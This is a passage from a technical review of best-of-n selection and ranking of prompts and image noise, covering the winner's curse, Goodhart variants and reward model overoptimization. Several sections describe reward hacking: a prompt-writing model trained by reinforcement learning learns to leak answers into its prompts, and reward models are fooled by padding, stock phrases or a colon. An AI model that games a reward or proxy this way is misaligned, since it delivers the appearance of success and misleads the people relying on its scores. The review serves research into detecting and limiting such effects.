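Kim and Mills also counted how often the selected picture beat the one from random noise. They used SDXL, 100 prompts, and predictors trained to predict HPSv2. They also scored the pictures with three metrics that the predictors had not been trained on.

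| Metric that compares the pictures | CA-I wins | CA-E wins | EnCat wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 52 | 55 | 58 |
| HPSv3 | 54 | 57 | 61 |
| PickScore | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| ImageReward | 39 | 41 | 43 |
| All four at once | 12 | 14 | 16 |

If selection made no difference, the selected picture should win 50 times on each metric, give or take five. EnCat's 58 wins on HPSv2 and 43 on ImageReward are compatible with chance. Its 61 wins on HPSv3 are harder to explain by chance, though 61 is the highest of 12 single-metric counts.

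A perfect predictor would win about 99 times out of 100, because the best of 100 noise samples beats the other 99. By the gain formula, a win rate of 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between predicted and real scores within a prompt. This is far below the pooled correlations of around 0.7 that CA-E and EnCat reached on DreamShaper.

The low counts for ImageReward suggest that a gain on one metric doesn't necessarily carry over to another, though only some image models showed this pattern. Selecting prompts with EnCat raised the average ImageReward score from 1.078 to 1.100 on Hunyuan-DiT but lowered it from 0.851 to 0.845 on SDXL. Kim and Mills conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore are better training targets than ImageReward because improvements on them transfer more often. They trained their predictors only on HPSv2 and PickScore, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen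 with ImageReward as the target.

Even a very small gain may be worthwhile if it takes almost no extra time. The next table compares the time to rank 100 noise samples with the time to generate one picture.

| Image model and hardware | One picture | CA-I ranking | CA-E ranking | EnCat ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-DiT, A100 | 17.9 s | 43.6 s | 0.12 s | 0.11 s |
| PixArt-Σ, A100 | 17.1 s | 65.4 s | 4.4 s | 4.9 s |
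| SDXL, DGX Spark | 20.4 s | 41.0 s | 0.09 s | 0.08 s |

CA-I is the slowest and least useful design. For PixArt-Σ, its ranking takes nearly as long as generating four pictures. The other two designs add less than 1% to the generation time for Hunyuan-DiT and SDXL. By these figures, they add more than a quarter for PixArt-Σ, but Kim and Mills measured slightly shorter total times with ranking than without, so the PixArt-Σ timings are not exact.

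### Writing a new prompt for each question

The gain from choosing prompts per question also depends on whether questions need different prompts. Batorski and Swoboda (2025), in *GPS*, tested this with the General Per-Sample Prompter. A language model writes several prompts for each question, a second model answers the question with each prompt, and the system returns the most common answer. It therefore needs several generations per question, and it does not rank the prompts with a classifier. Both models were versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

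The prompt writer was trained by reinforcement learning on maths, logic and programming tasks and received a reward when its prompt led to a right answer. This encourages it to solve the question itself and put the answer in the prompt. Batorski and Swoboda tried two remedies. In one, another language model checks each prompt for a leaked answer and lowers the reward if it finds one. In the other, the training procedure sometimes tests a prompt on other questions from the same task, where a leaked answer would be useless.

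On 2,000 unseen maths problems, prompts from a prompt-writing model trained without these remedies did more harm as the answering model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, plausibly because a small model's mistakes in the prompt stop a larger model from solving problems it could have solved alone. If a ranker learned to favour prompts that contain an answer, part of its measured gain would likewise come from the model that writes the prompts.

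On GSM8K, the system scored 87.6%, compared with 86.2% for the best method that tunes one prompt for the whole dataset and 78.2% for a handwritten prompt. The 1.4-point advantage over the tuned prompt is small, and the vote over several answers may account for some of it.

Batorski and Swoboda made a more direct comparison on three tasks outside the training data. They trained another prompt writer that was not given the individual input, so it wrote one prompt per task. Higher scores are better on every measure.

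| Task | Measure | Prompt for each input | One prompt for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling subjective from objective sentences | Accuracy | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Simplifying sentences | SARI | 48.1 | 44.1 |
| Summarising chats | ROUGE-1 | 40.0 | 36.9 |

SARI and ROUGE-1 both compare the output with texts that people wrote. Using a separate prompt for each input improved results on the two writing tasks but worsened them on the classification task. Batorski and Swoboda suggest that one good prompt is enough when a task has only a few coarse categories, while simplification and summarisation benefit from instructions suited to the text. If so, a prompt ranker would also have more room to improve results on writing tasks, but these are harder to grade, which makes the ranker harder to train.

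### Generating from the bottom-ranked candidate too

When gains are as small as those for image noise, it helps to test the lowest-ranked candidate too. Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *NoiseRater* for noise used in training. An image model learns by removing noise added to pictures during training, and their rater scores different noise samples for the same picture. To train the rater, they weighted the noise samples by its scores, updated the image model for several steps, and then adjusted the rater to lower the image model's error on separate pictures.

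They then trained image models with the top-scored noise from each pool, random noise, or the bottom-scored noise. Top-scored noise gave better results than random noise and bottom-scored noise gave worse ones, although both kinds of selection required the same compute per training step. This does not show that selecting the starting noise for a finished model works, but the same three-way comparison would suit an input ranker. If the top and bottom candidates both did better than a random one, the gain would have to come from a side effect of selection rather than the order of the scores.

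Comparing top-scoring prompts with bottom-scoring ones, rather than with random ones, also makes small effects easier to detect. If the scores work equally well at both ends, the gap is twice as large, so a test needs only about a quarter as many prompts to detect it.

A test of ranking still has to include a randomly chosen candidate. Qi, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Noises Are Created Equally*, compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring of 100 noise samples. To score each sample, they first generated a picture from it, then ran the refinement process backwards to recover the noise and measured how similar it was to the original. They treated noise with higher similarity as more stable. On 200 prompts, the most stable noise averaged 28.43 on HPSv2 (here on a scale up to 100) and the least stable 28.14. PickScore very slightly favoured the least stable noise.

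The comparison doesn't include random noise, so it doesn't show whether the method finds good noise or only avoids bad noise. If the method does both equally, the gain over random noise is half the gap, or about 0.0014 on the scale that Kim and Mills use. That is well within the range of their gains.

Zhao and colleagues also removed information from the rater to find out what its performance depended on. It lost most of its advantage without the timestep, which sets how much noise the procedure adds. A developer could test a noise ranker for images in a similar way. A predictor given only the prompt cannot rank noise, so its pooled correlation would show how much of a figure like 0.73 comes from recognising prompts. Testing a predictor given only the noise would show whether some samples are good for every prompt.

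### Missing comparisons that existing data could supply

Neither Prompt-OIRL nor the image study shows how the gain from a fixed ranker grows with the number of candidates. Sun and colleagues varied the number of training prompts, but this changed both the candidates and the data the classifier learned from. Kim and Mills compared selection from 100 candidates with a random choice, but not with the best of the 100, which would have required generating 100 pictures for every test prompt.

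A smaller version of both comparisons needs no new pictures. The 500 held-out test prompts in the image study already have 20 scored pictures each. Sort the 20 noise samples for a prompt by predicted score, from lowest to highest, and let g_k be the real score of the picture in position k. If someone draws n of the 20 at random and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, position k wins with probability

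P(k wins) = C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(20, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the draws in which the other n − 1 samples all rank lower. The average real score after selection is the sum of P(k wins) × g_k over all positions.

The random-choice baseline is the value at n = 1, the average score of all 20 pictures. Larger values of n give the rest of the curve, up to 20 candidates. Sorting by the real scores instead of the predicted ones gives the oracle for each n. The same calculation works for Prompt-OIRL, using the recorded answers under the six training prompts and the ten held-out ones, provided the classifier stays the same for every n. The best single prompt also belongs on the Prompt-OIRL chart, since it accounted for most of the improvement over a random prompt.

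## Why the top-ranked candidate disappoints

The top-ranked candidate usually succeeds less often than its score predicts. Depending on the kind of error the classifier makes, ranking may still help, but less than predicted, or it may systematically select candidates that are worse than average.

### The winner's curse

In the example used for the gain formula, wordings succeed 50% of the time on average, with a spread of 0.10, and the best of 16 succeeds with a probability of about 0.59. Suppose the classifier's scores also average 0.50 but have a standard deviation of 0.20. The top score is then much higher than 0.59 on average:

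average top score = 0.50 + m(16) × 0.20 = 0.50 + 1.77 × 0.20 = 0.85

Each score is the true probability plus a random error. The errors average zero, so the classifier has no general bias towards high scores, but their standard deviation is 0.17, larger than that of the true probabilities. A candidate can therefore rank first because it is good or because its error is large and positive. In this example, only a quarter of the top candidate's lead over the average score comes from a higher true probability.

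*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints its examples. If three options have the same true value and someone picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is on average too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54 standard deviations.

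Real differences between the candidates reduce the excess, because the best one then wins more often. If the true values of three candidates lie one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54. Smith and Winkler gave 0.22 for this case in the original article because of an error in their simulation, which they corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Errors that all candidates share do not contribute to the curse, because they do not affect which one wins.

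Ben-Haim's proof of the curse assumes only that each score is right on average. The top-ranked candidate's score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's, and its true success probability is no higher. Its score minus its true probability is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best candidate. That difference averages zero for the best candidate, so the top-ranked candidate's score must be right or too high on average.

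*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in prompt selection. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the best one replaced the old version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The errors came from the small number of questions, not from a classifier, but the same formula applies to a single round. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

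### Noise shrinks the gain without reversing it

In the example with 16 wordings, candidates with a given score have an average success probability of

0.50 + 0.25 × (score − 0.50)

The slope is positive, so candidates with higher scores are better on average, and stronger selection keeps raising the success rate. With 100 candidates, the top score would average about 1.00 and the success rate about 0.63. The noise halves the gain from a perfect score and makes the forecast far too optimistic, but choosing the top-ranked candidate still works better on average than choosing at random.

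Noise can lead to replacing an existing prompt with a worse one. Hu and Tang consider a new version that is worse than the old one by one standard deviation of the error. It appears better about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation. Such mistakes are a practical risk, since only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round in their experiments improved on the current instruction.

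### Scores that already allow for the curse

The winner's curse disappears if you replace each candidate's score with its *posterior mean*, which is its average true success probability given all the candidates' scores and any prior knowledge about how good candidates tend to be. Smith and Winkler recommend ranking by this number. This works because the scores determine the winner, and the winner's posterior mean is by definition its average success probability given those scores. This is true for every possible set of scores, so it is also true on average.

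In the example, each posterior mean is the score moved three quarters of the way towards 0.50. This lowers the top score from 0.85 to 0.59, which matches the true success rate. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the correction fixes the forecast but doesn't change which candidate is chosen.

The order can change if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose an unusual wording scores 0.90, but scores for such wordings should be moved nine-tenths of the way toward 0.50. Its posterior mean is 0.54. A familiar wording that scores 0.70 and should be moved only halfway toward 0.50 has a posterior mean of 0.60, so it should rank higher.

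Ben-Haim points out that someone has to supply the prior the method needs. Hu and Tang estimate it from the measurements, by subtracting the variance due to noise from the total variance among the candidates. In the example, this gives 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01, a quarter of the total. In one of their tests with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average before this adjustment and within 0.6 points of the truth after it. The noise is harder to estimate for a classifier, because its errors do not come from a known number of test questions.

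Calibration over pooled items is not enough to remove the curse. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with every wording succeeding 80% of the time, and half are hard, with every wording succeeding 40% of the time. The classifier gives a score of 0.7 to three quarters of the wordings of easy questions and one quarter of the wordings of hard ones, and 0.5 to the rest. Of all the wordings that score 0.7, the share that succeed is

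0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70

The same calculation gives 0.50 for the wordings that score 0.5, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. When we select the highest-scoring of 16 wordings for each question, nearly every selected wording scores 0.7, because even hard questions have at least one such wording 99% of the time. But half of the selected wordings now belong to hard questions, and only 60% succeed, which is ten points below the forecast and no better than without selection.

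*On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012), which is about choosing adverts by predicted clicks, explains that predictions stay calibrated after selection if the decision to keep a candidate depends only on its own score. Keeping every wording above 0.6 would therefore still give a 70% success rate. Best-of-n also depends on the other candidates' scores, which help indicate how hard the question is, because an easy question will have about twelve wordings that score 0.7 and a hard one about four. The posterior mean given all 16 scores would usually be close to the true 0.8 or 0.4.

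### Candidates unlike the training data

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes a further problem in advertising systems. The training data contain only adverts that the system showed in the past, but the system must rank many others. This makes its predictions for the adverts it selects even less accurate. A prompt ranker has the same problem if it learned from one kind of wording and has to score another.

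Suppose the wordings in the training data ask for one to four steps of reasoning, and the true success rate with k steps is 0.40 + 0.10k − 0.01k². The best-fitting straight line for one to four steps is 0.45 + 0.05k.

| Steps requested | True success rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The line fits the wordings in the training data almost exactly. But if a paraphraser produces a wording that asks for ten steps, that wording gets by far the highest score, although it works worse than any other in the table. Shrinking the scores would not help, because a developer who checked the classifier on familiar wordings would find hardly any error to correct for.

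How badly a classifier extrapolates depends on its type. Boosted trees, which Prompt-OIRL uses, give the same prediction for all values beyond their outermost split, so they would score ten steps about the same as four. That score would still be too high, but the ten-step wording would not win by a wide margin. A linear probe's score would keep rising with the number of steps, and the sigmoid would keep the probability below 1 without changing the ranking.

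The problem is well known in research on designing molecules and robot bodies, where testing a design is expensive. *Design-Bench* (2022) describes the obvious approach of training a network on designs with known values, then changing a design to raise its predicted value. The resulting designs are usually unlike the training data, and the network's predictions for them are too high. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) also describes the main difficulty as avoiding designs whose value the network greatly overestimates, and *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) notes that searches often encounter inaccurate predictions.

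Staying close to the training data reduces these errors but also limits the gain. According to *Design-Bench*, the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) similarly says that the data may poorly cover the region with the best designs. One remedy, described in the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), is to train the predictor to underestimate unfamiliar designs.

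Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem than a search that can change a design freely, because it only chooses among the candidates it samples. With image noise, the new noise draws come from the same distribution as the training draws. Paraphrases are riskier. If 2% of them are unlike anything in the training data, a sample of four has an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. If the classifier overrates these paraphrases, a larger n makes it more likely that one of them is ranked first.

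### Cues that accompany success without causing it

A classifier can also learn to rely on a feature that has no effect on the result. Suppose that half of the wordings in the training data are clear and succeed 70% of the time, and half are unclear and succeed 50% of the time. Writers who took care to be clear also tended to write more, so 80% of the clear wordings are long, compared with 20% of the unclear ones. A classifier that detects length but not clarity learns to score long wordings 0.66 and short ones 0.54. As long as people keep writing the same way, choosing a long wording raises the success rate from 60% to 66%.

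A program that produces candidates can add length without adding clarity. Suppose it starts with short wordings, half of them clear, and pads half of them at random. The ranker still scores padded wordings at 0.66, but they now succeed 60% of the time, the same as the others, so choosing them gains nothing. If the padding lowers the generator's success rate by five percentage points, the ranker always ranks the worse kind of wording higher. Stock phrases such as "think carefully" can cause the same error, because a program can add them to any prompt.

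Most of the evidence for such cues comes from reward models, which grade finished answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding the word "Solution" or even a single colon could lead language-model judges to score an answer highly regardless of its quality. It also notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, so good results on familiar data do not rule out such weaknesses.

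One test for length bias is to write longer and shorter versions of an answer with the same content and compare their scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Decomposition* (2026) did this and reports that its modified reward models did not favour the longer versions. *Reward Auditor* (2025) also varies the prompt, for example by adding quotation marks for emphasis or extra spaces around punctuation. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the reWordBench benchmark, which applies 28 kinds of rewriting designed to preserve meaning. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) propose ways to make reward models rely less on such surface features.

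An input classifier probably has similar weaknesses, since it also learns from whatever happens to accompany success in its data. A developer can check by padding some prompts without changing the request and running the generator on both versions. If the padding raises the scores but not the success rate, the classifier relies on a false cue.

### Rare but very large errors

The formulas for the winner's curse assume normally distributed errors, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens without this assumption. It defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and examines the average V when U is very high.

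The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, although it looks like the normal distribution near the middle.

The next table compares the two kinds of error. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and each kind of error has a variance of 3, so the proportions are the same as in the winner's curse example. All values are relative to the average candidate.

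| Proxy reward | Average true reward, normal errors | Average true reward, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a good candidate with a fairly large error, because an enormous error on an ordinary candidate is less likely. When errors are heavy-tailed, the enormous error is the more likely explanation. Heavy tails also make very high scores much more common, with about one candidate in 900 scoring above 10, compared with one in 3.5 million under normal errors.

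Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns, assuming that the error is independent of the true reward and that the true reward has a finite mean. If the error's tail is slightly heavier than the basic definition requires and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward of the candidates above the threshold for U falls back to that of a random candidate as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, that average instead grows without limit. A success probability cannot exceed 1, so for an input ranker the second result can at most mean that selection keeps helping.

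Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give a case where light-tailed errors are not enough without it. The true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's errors are normal with a variance of 4 for candidates whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from candidates in that range, so the average true reward of the top scorers stops growing. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but it should be 1, because candidates with a true reward near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score.

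Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the collapse when training uses a KL penalty. The bound does not protect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Suppose 1% of wordings score 0.99 but succeed only 50% of the time, like the average wording, while all other scores are correct and never exceed 0.90. Best-of-16 picks an overrated wording 15% of the time. Best-of-500 picks one more than 99% of the time, so its gain over the average wording is almost zero.

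It is unclear how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When the larger model scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model, the scores were close to normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and a classifier of prompts may not have the same kind of errors.

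### Which errors can reverse the gain

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which correspond roughly to the errors described above.

| Variant | Cause in an input ranker | Can the winner be worse than a random candidate, on average? |
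|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Random errors in the scores | No, if the errors are independent of quality |
| Extremal | Selection reaches candidates unlike the training data | Yes |
| Causal | Someone changes a cue, which breaks its link with success | Yes |
| Adversarial | Someone writes candidates in order to win | Yes |

Independent errors, even heavy-tailed ones, cannot make selection worse than a random choice, because when good and bad candidates have the same distribution of errors, a better candidate is at least as likely to score above any threshold. Heavy tails can still make stronger selection worse than weaker selection, as the table of proxy and true rewards shows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful, and shows that the tail of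 the error determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach to errors that are not independent of the goal.

The top-ranked candidate can be worse than a random one only if the classifier overrates candidates that are worse than average, like the ten-step wording or the padded prompts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to counter, because Bayesian estimates such as the posterior mean correct for it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because a classifier can work well on all ordinary candidates and then fail suddenly on extreme ones.

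Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case where a measure and a goal share a cause but have no direct link. Item difficulty is such a cause. A ranker that detects only difficulty chooses arbitrarily among the wordings of a question, so ranking them brings no benefit but does no harm.

The causal variant requires someone to change the candidates, for example by lengthening prompts rather than just choosing long ones. In the adversarial variant, that person has a goal of their own. If a prompt library paid authors each time the ranker chose their template, they would have a reason to add phrases that raise the score. Training a prompt-writing model to maximise the classifier's score would similarly favour those phrases.

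*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that strong selection lowered the true reward, although its authors did not expect adversarial effects from the models they used. Independent errors cannot explain this result if the reward models' errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depended on the true reward, so that the answers the reward model overrated most also had features that made them worse.

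## How the true reward changes as selection gets stronger

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true reward of the selected outputs at many strengths of selection, and having people judge that many outputs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a *gold reward model* of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They could then select answers by proxy score and check the gold scores of those answers.

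### The 2022 curves

The generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 labelled pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and kept 10% for validation. They optimised against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, *reinforcement learning*, which repeatedly adjusts the generator so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

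Two formulas describe the gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gain in gold score over an unselected answer. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

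The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 0.83, at a divergence of 2.8 nats, or n = 43. If a better proxy halves β, the peak gain doubles to 1.67, but reaching it takes 11.1 nats, or an n of about 180,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at zero, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the curve to hold for very weak optimisation.

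The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the gold scores well in later runs up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The curves average over many questions, and a single question can behave quite differently. Here are the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
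|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is "a sponge," but the gold model scores "a pothole" slightly higher. A gold score can therefore differ from what people want, and Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their experiment.

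### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so by the formula a larger proxy also allows more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

The amount of training data also mattered, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times only lowered the validation loss from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

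Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. That assumption is even less reliable for a success classifier, whose pooled loss can be low just because it separates easy items from hard ones.

The size of the generator made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this comparison covers only two sizes. It also cites later work on training the generator directly on preferences, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

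### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and it began to over-optimise at a higher divergence. This doesn't make it safer, because the divergence includes every change in the outputs, even changes that affect neither reward, which makes it a poor way to compare methods. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, whereas it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning.

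The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same early gain in gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

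They also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new proxy, the predicted extra gain is βd ln(k). This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the stages' distances sum to d. Each doubling of k adds the same gain, whether from one proxy to two or from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller and smaller gains.

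### When the curve can turn only once

The parabola came from fitting data. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead ask which shapes are mathematically possible. They start from the same description of best-of-n as the earlier formula

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

where u is a candidate's percentile by proxy score and Q(u) is the average true reward at that percentile. Their theorem states that V(n) either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This leaves four shapes.

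| Shape | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Always rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Always falls |

The theorem assumes independent candidates without tied scores. It covers any selection method, including best-of-n, that shifts weight towards higher percentiles in a sufficiently regular way as it gets stronger. The true reward only has to be bounded and non-negative.

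That last assumption is too weak. One counterexample is Q(u) = u − u²⁰ + u⁴⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 1. The average of uᵏ after best-of-n is n/(n + k), so V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20) + n/(n + 400). V(n) rises to 0.65 at n = 5, falls to 0.35 at n = 84, and climbs back to 0.73 by n = 1,000. The published proof does not account for such cases because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

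The conclusion does hold if Q itself turns at most once. Integrating by parts and differentiating with respect to n gives the slope of V:

V′(n) = ∫₀¹ Q′(u) × (−ln u) × uⁿ du

Suppose Q rises up to some percentile c and falls after it. Dividing the slope by cⁿ keeps its sign and replaces uⁿ in the integral with (u/c)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks for u < c, where Q′ is positive, and grows for u > c, where Q′ is negative. The integral therefore decreases, so it crosses zero at most once. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a Q that falls and then rises.

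### An example that peaks at eight candidates

Suppose the true reward at percentile u is

Q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰

It rises with the proxy score up to the 89th percentile, where it is 0.84, and then drops to 0.50 at the very top. After best-of-n, the average percentile is n/(n + 1) and the average true reward is

V(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20)

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
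|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.51 |

The true reward peaks near n = 8 and has lost most of its gain by n = 100. At the peak, 62% of the winners already come from above the 89th percentile, but selection still helps because it also removes the poor candidates at the bottom. As n grows further, the true reward approaches 0.50, so even extreme selection remains slightly better than choosing a candidate at random.

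Khalaf and colleagues give a quick test for the four shapes, based on the slope of Q at its two ends. If Q rises at u = 0 and falls at u = 1, the test predicts reward hacking. But the true reward may peak at a value of n below 1, which is impossible in practice because there must be at least one candidate. For example, with Q(u) = 0.5 + u − 1.5u², the test predicts an initial gain, but going from one candidate to two lowers the true reward from 0.50 to 0.42.

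They also looked for over-optimisation in trained reward models. Their proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were made noisy. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where over-optimisation appeared, the true reward rose and then fell, and an ordinary search could find a good n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n with the best n is optimal by a measure based on win rates but remains open to over-optimisation, so the choice of n matters even where best-of-n is the right method.

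### Outcomes that are simply right or wrong

A success classifier deals with outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this case for finished answers. Best-of-n returns a right answer only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

For n = 2, the within-item AUROC decides whether selection helps. Let p be the success rate of a random candidate and A the within-item AUROC. Both candidates succeed with probability p². Exactly one succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), and selection then picks it with probability A. Subtracting p gives

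gain = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

With p = 0.5 and A = 0.56, this is 0.03, about the same as the 0.028 in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5.

For large n, only the top of the score distributions matters. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, and wrong answers have a lower mean but vary more. Small n then favours right answers, but for large enough n nearly all the highest scores belong to wrong ones. Yano and colleagues estimate that the two sides draw level at

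n\* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.5 and 1, n\* is about 7. If the standard deviations are 1.25 and 1, it is about 3,000. A small difference in spread, which the AUROC hardly registers, can thus decide whether best-of-100 is safe.

The estimate is rough because it uses √(2 ln n) for the expected maximum, which is too high for small n. In the first case, if half of all answers are right, the average top scores of the two groups do not become equal until about n = 54.

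In this theory, the success rate from ranking finished answers usually approaches either 1 or 0 as n grows. The limit from ranking inputs will often lie in between, because the generator still makes random choices after selection. If the highest-scoring wordings succeed 80% of the time, the formula for V(n) gives a limit of 80%. Yano and colleagues did not test input ranking.

### How many labels support how much selection

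Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far one can optimise against a proxy trained on M comparisons. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. If the KL divergence may not exceed K, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

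The gain is thus at most on the order of √min(K, log M).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. One uses the divergence, where a standard inequality gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

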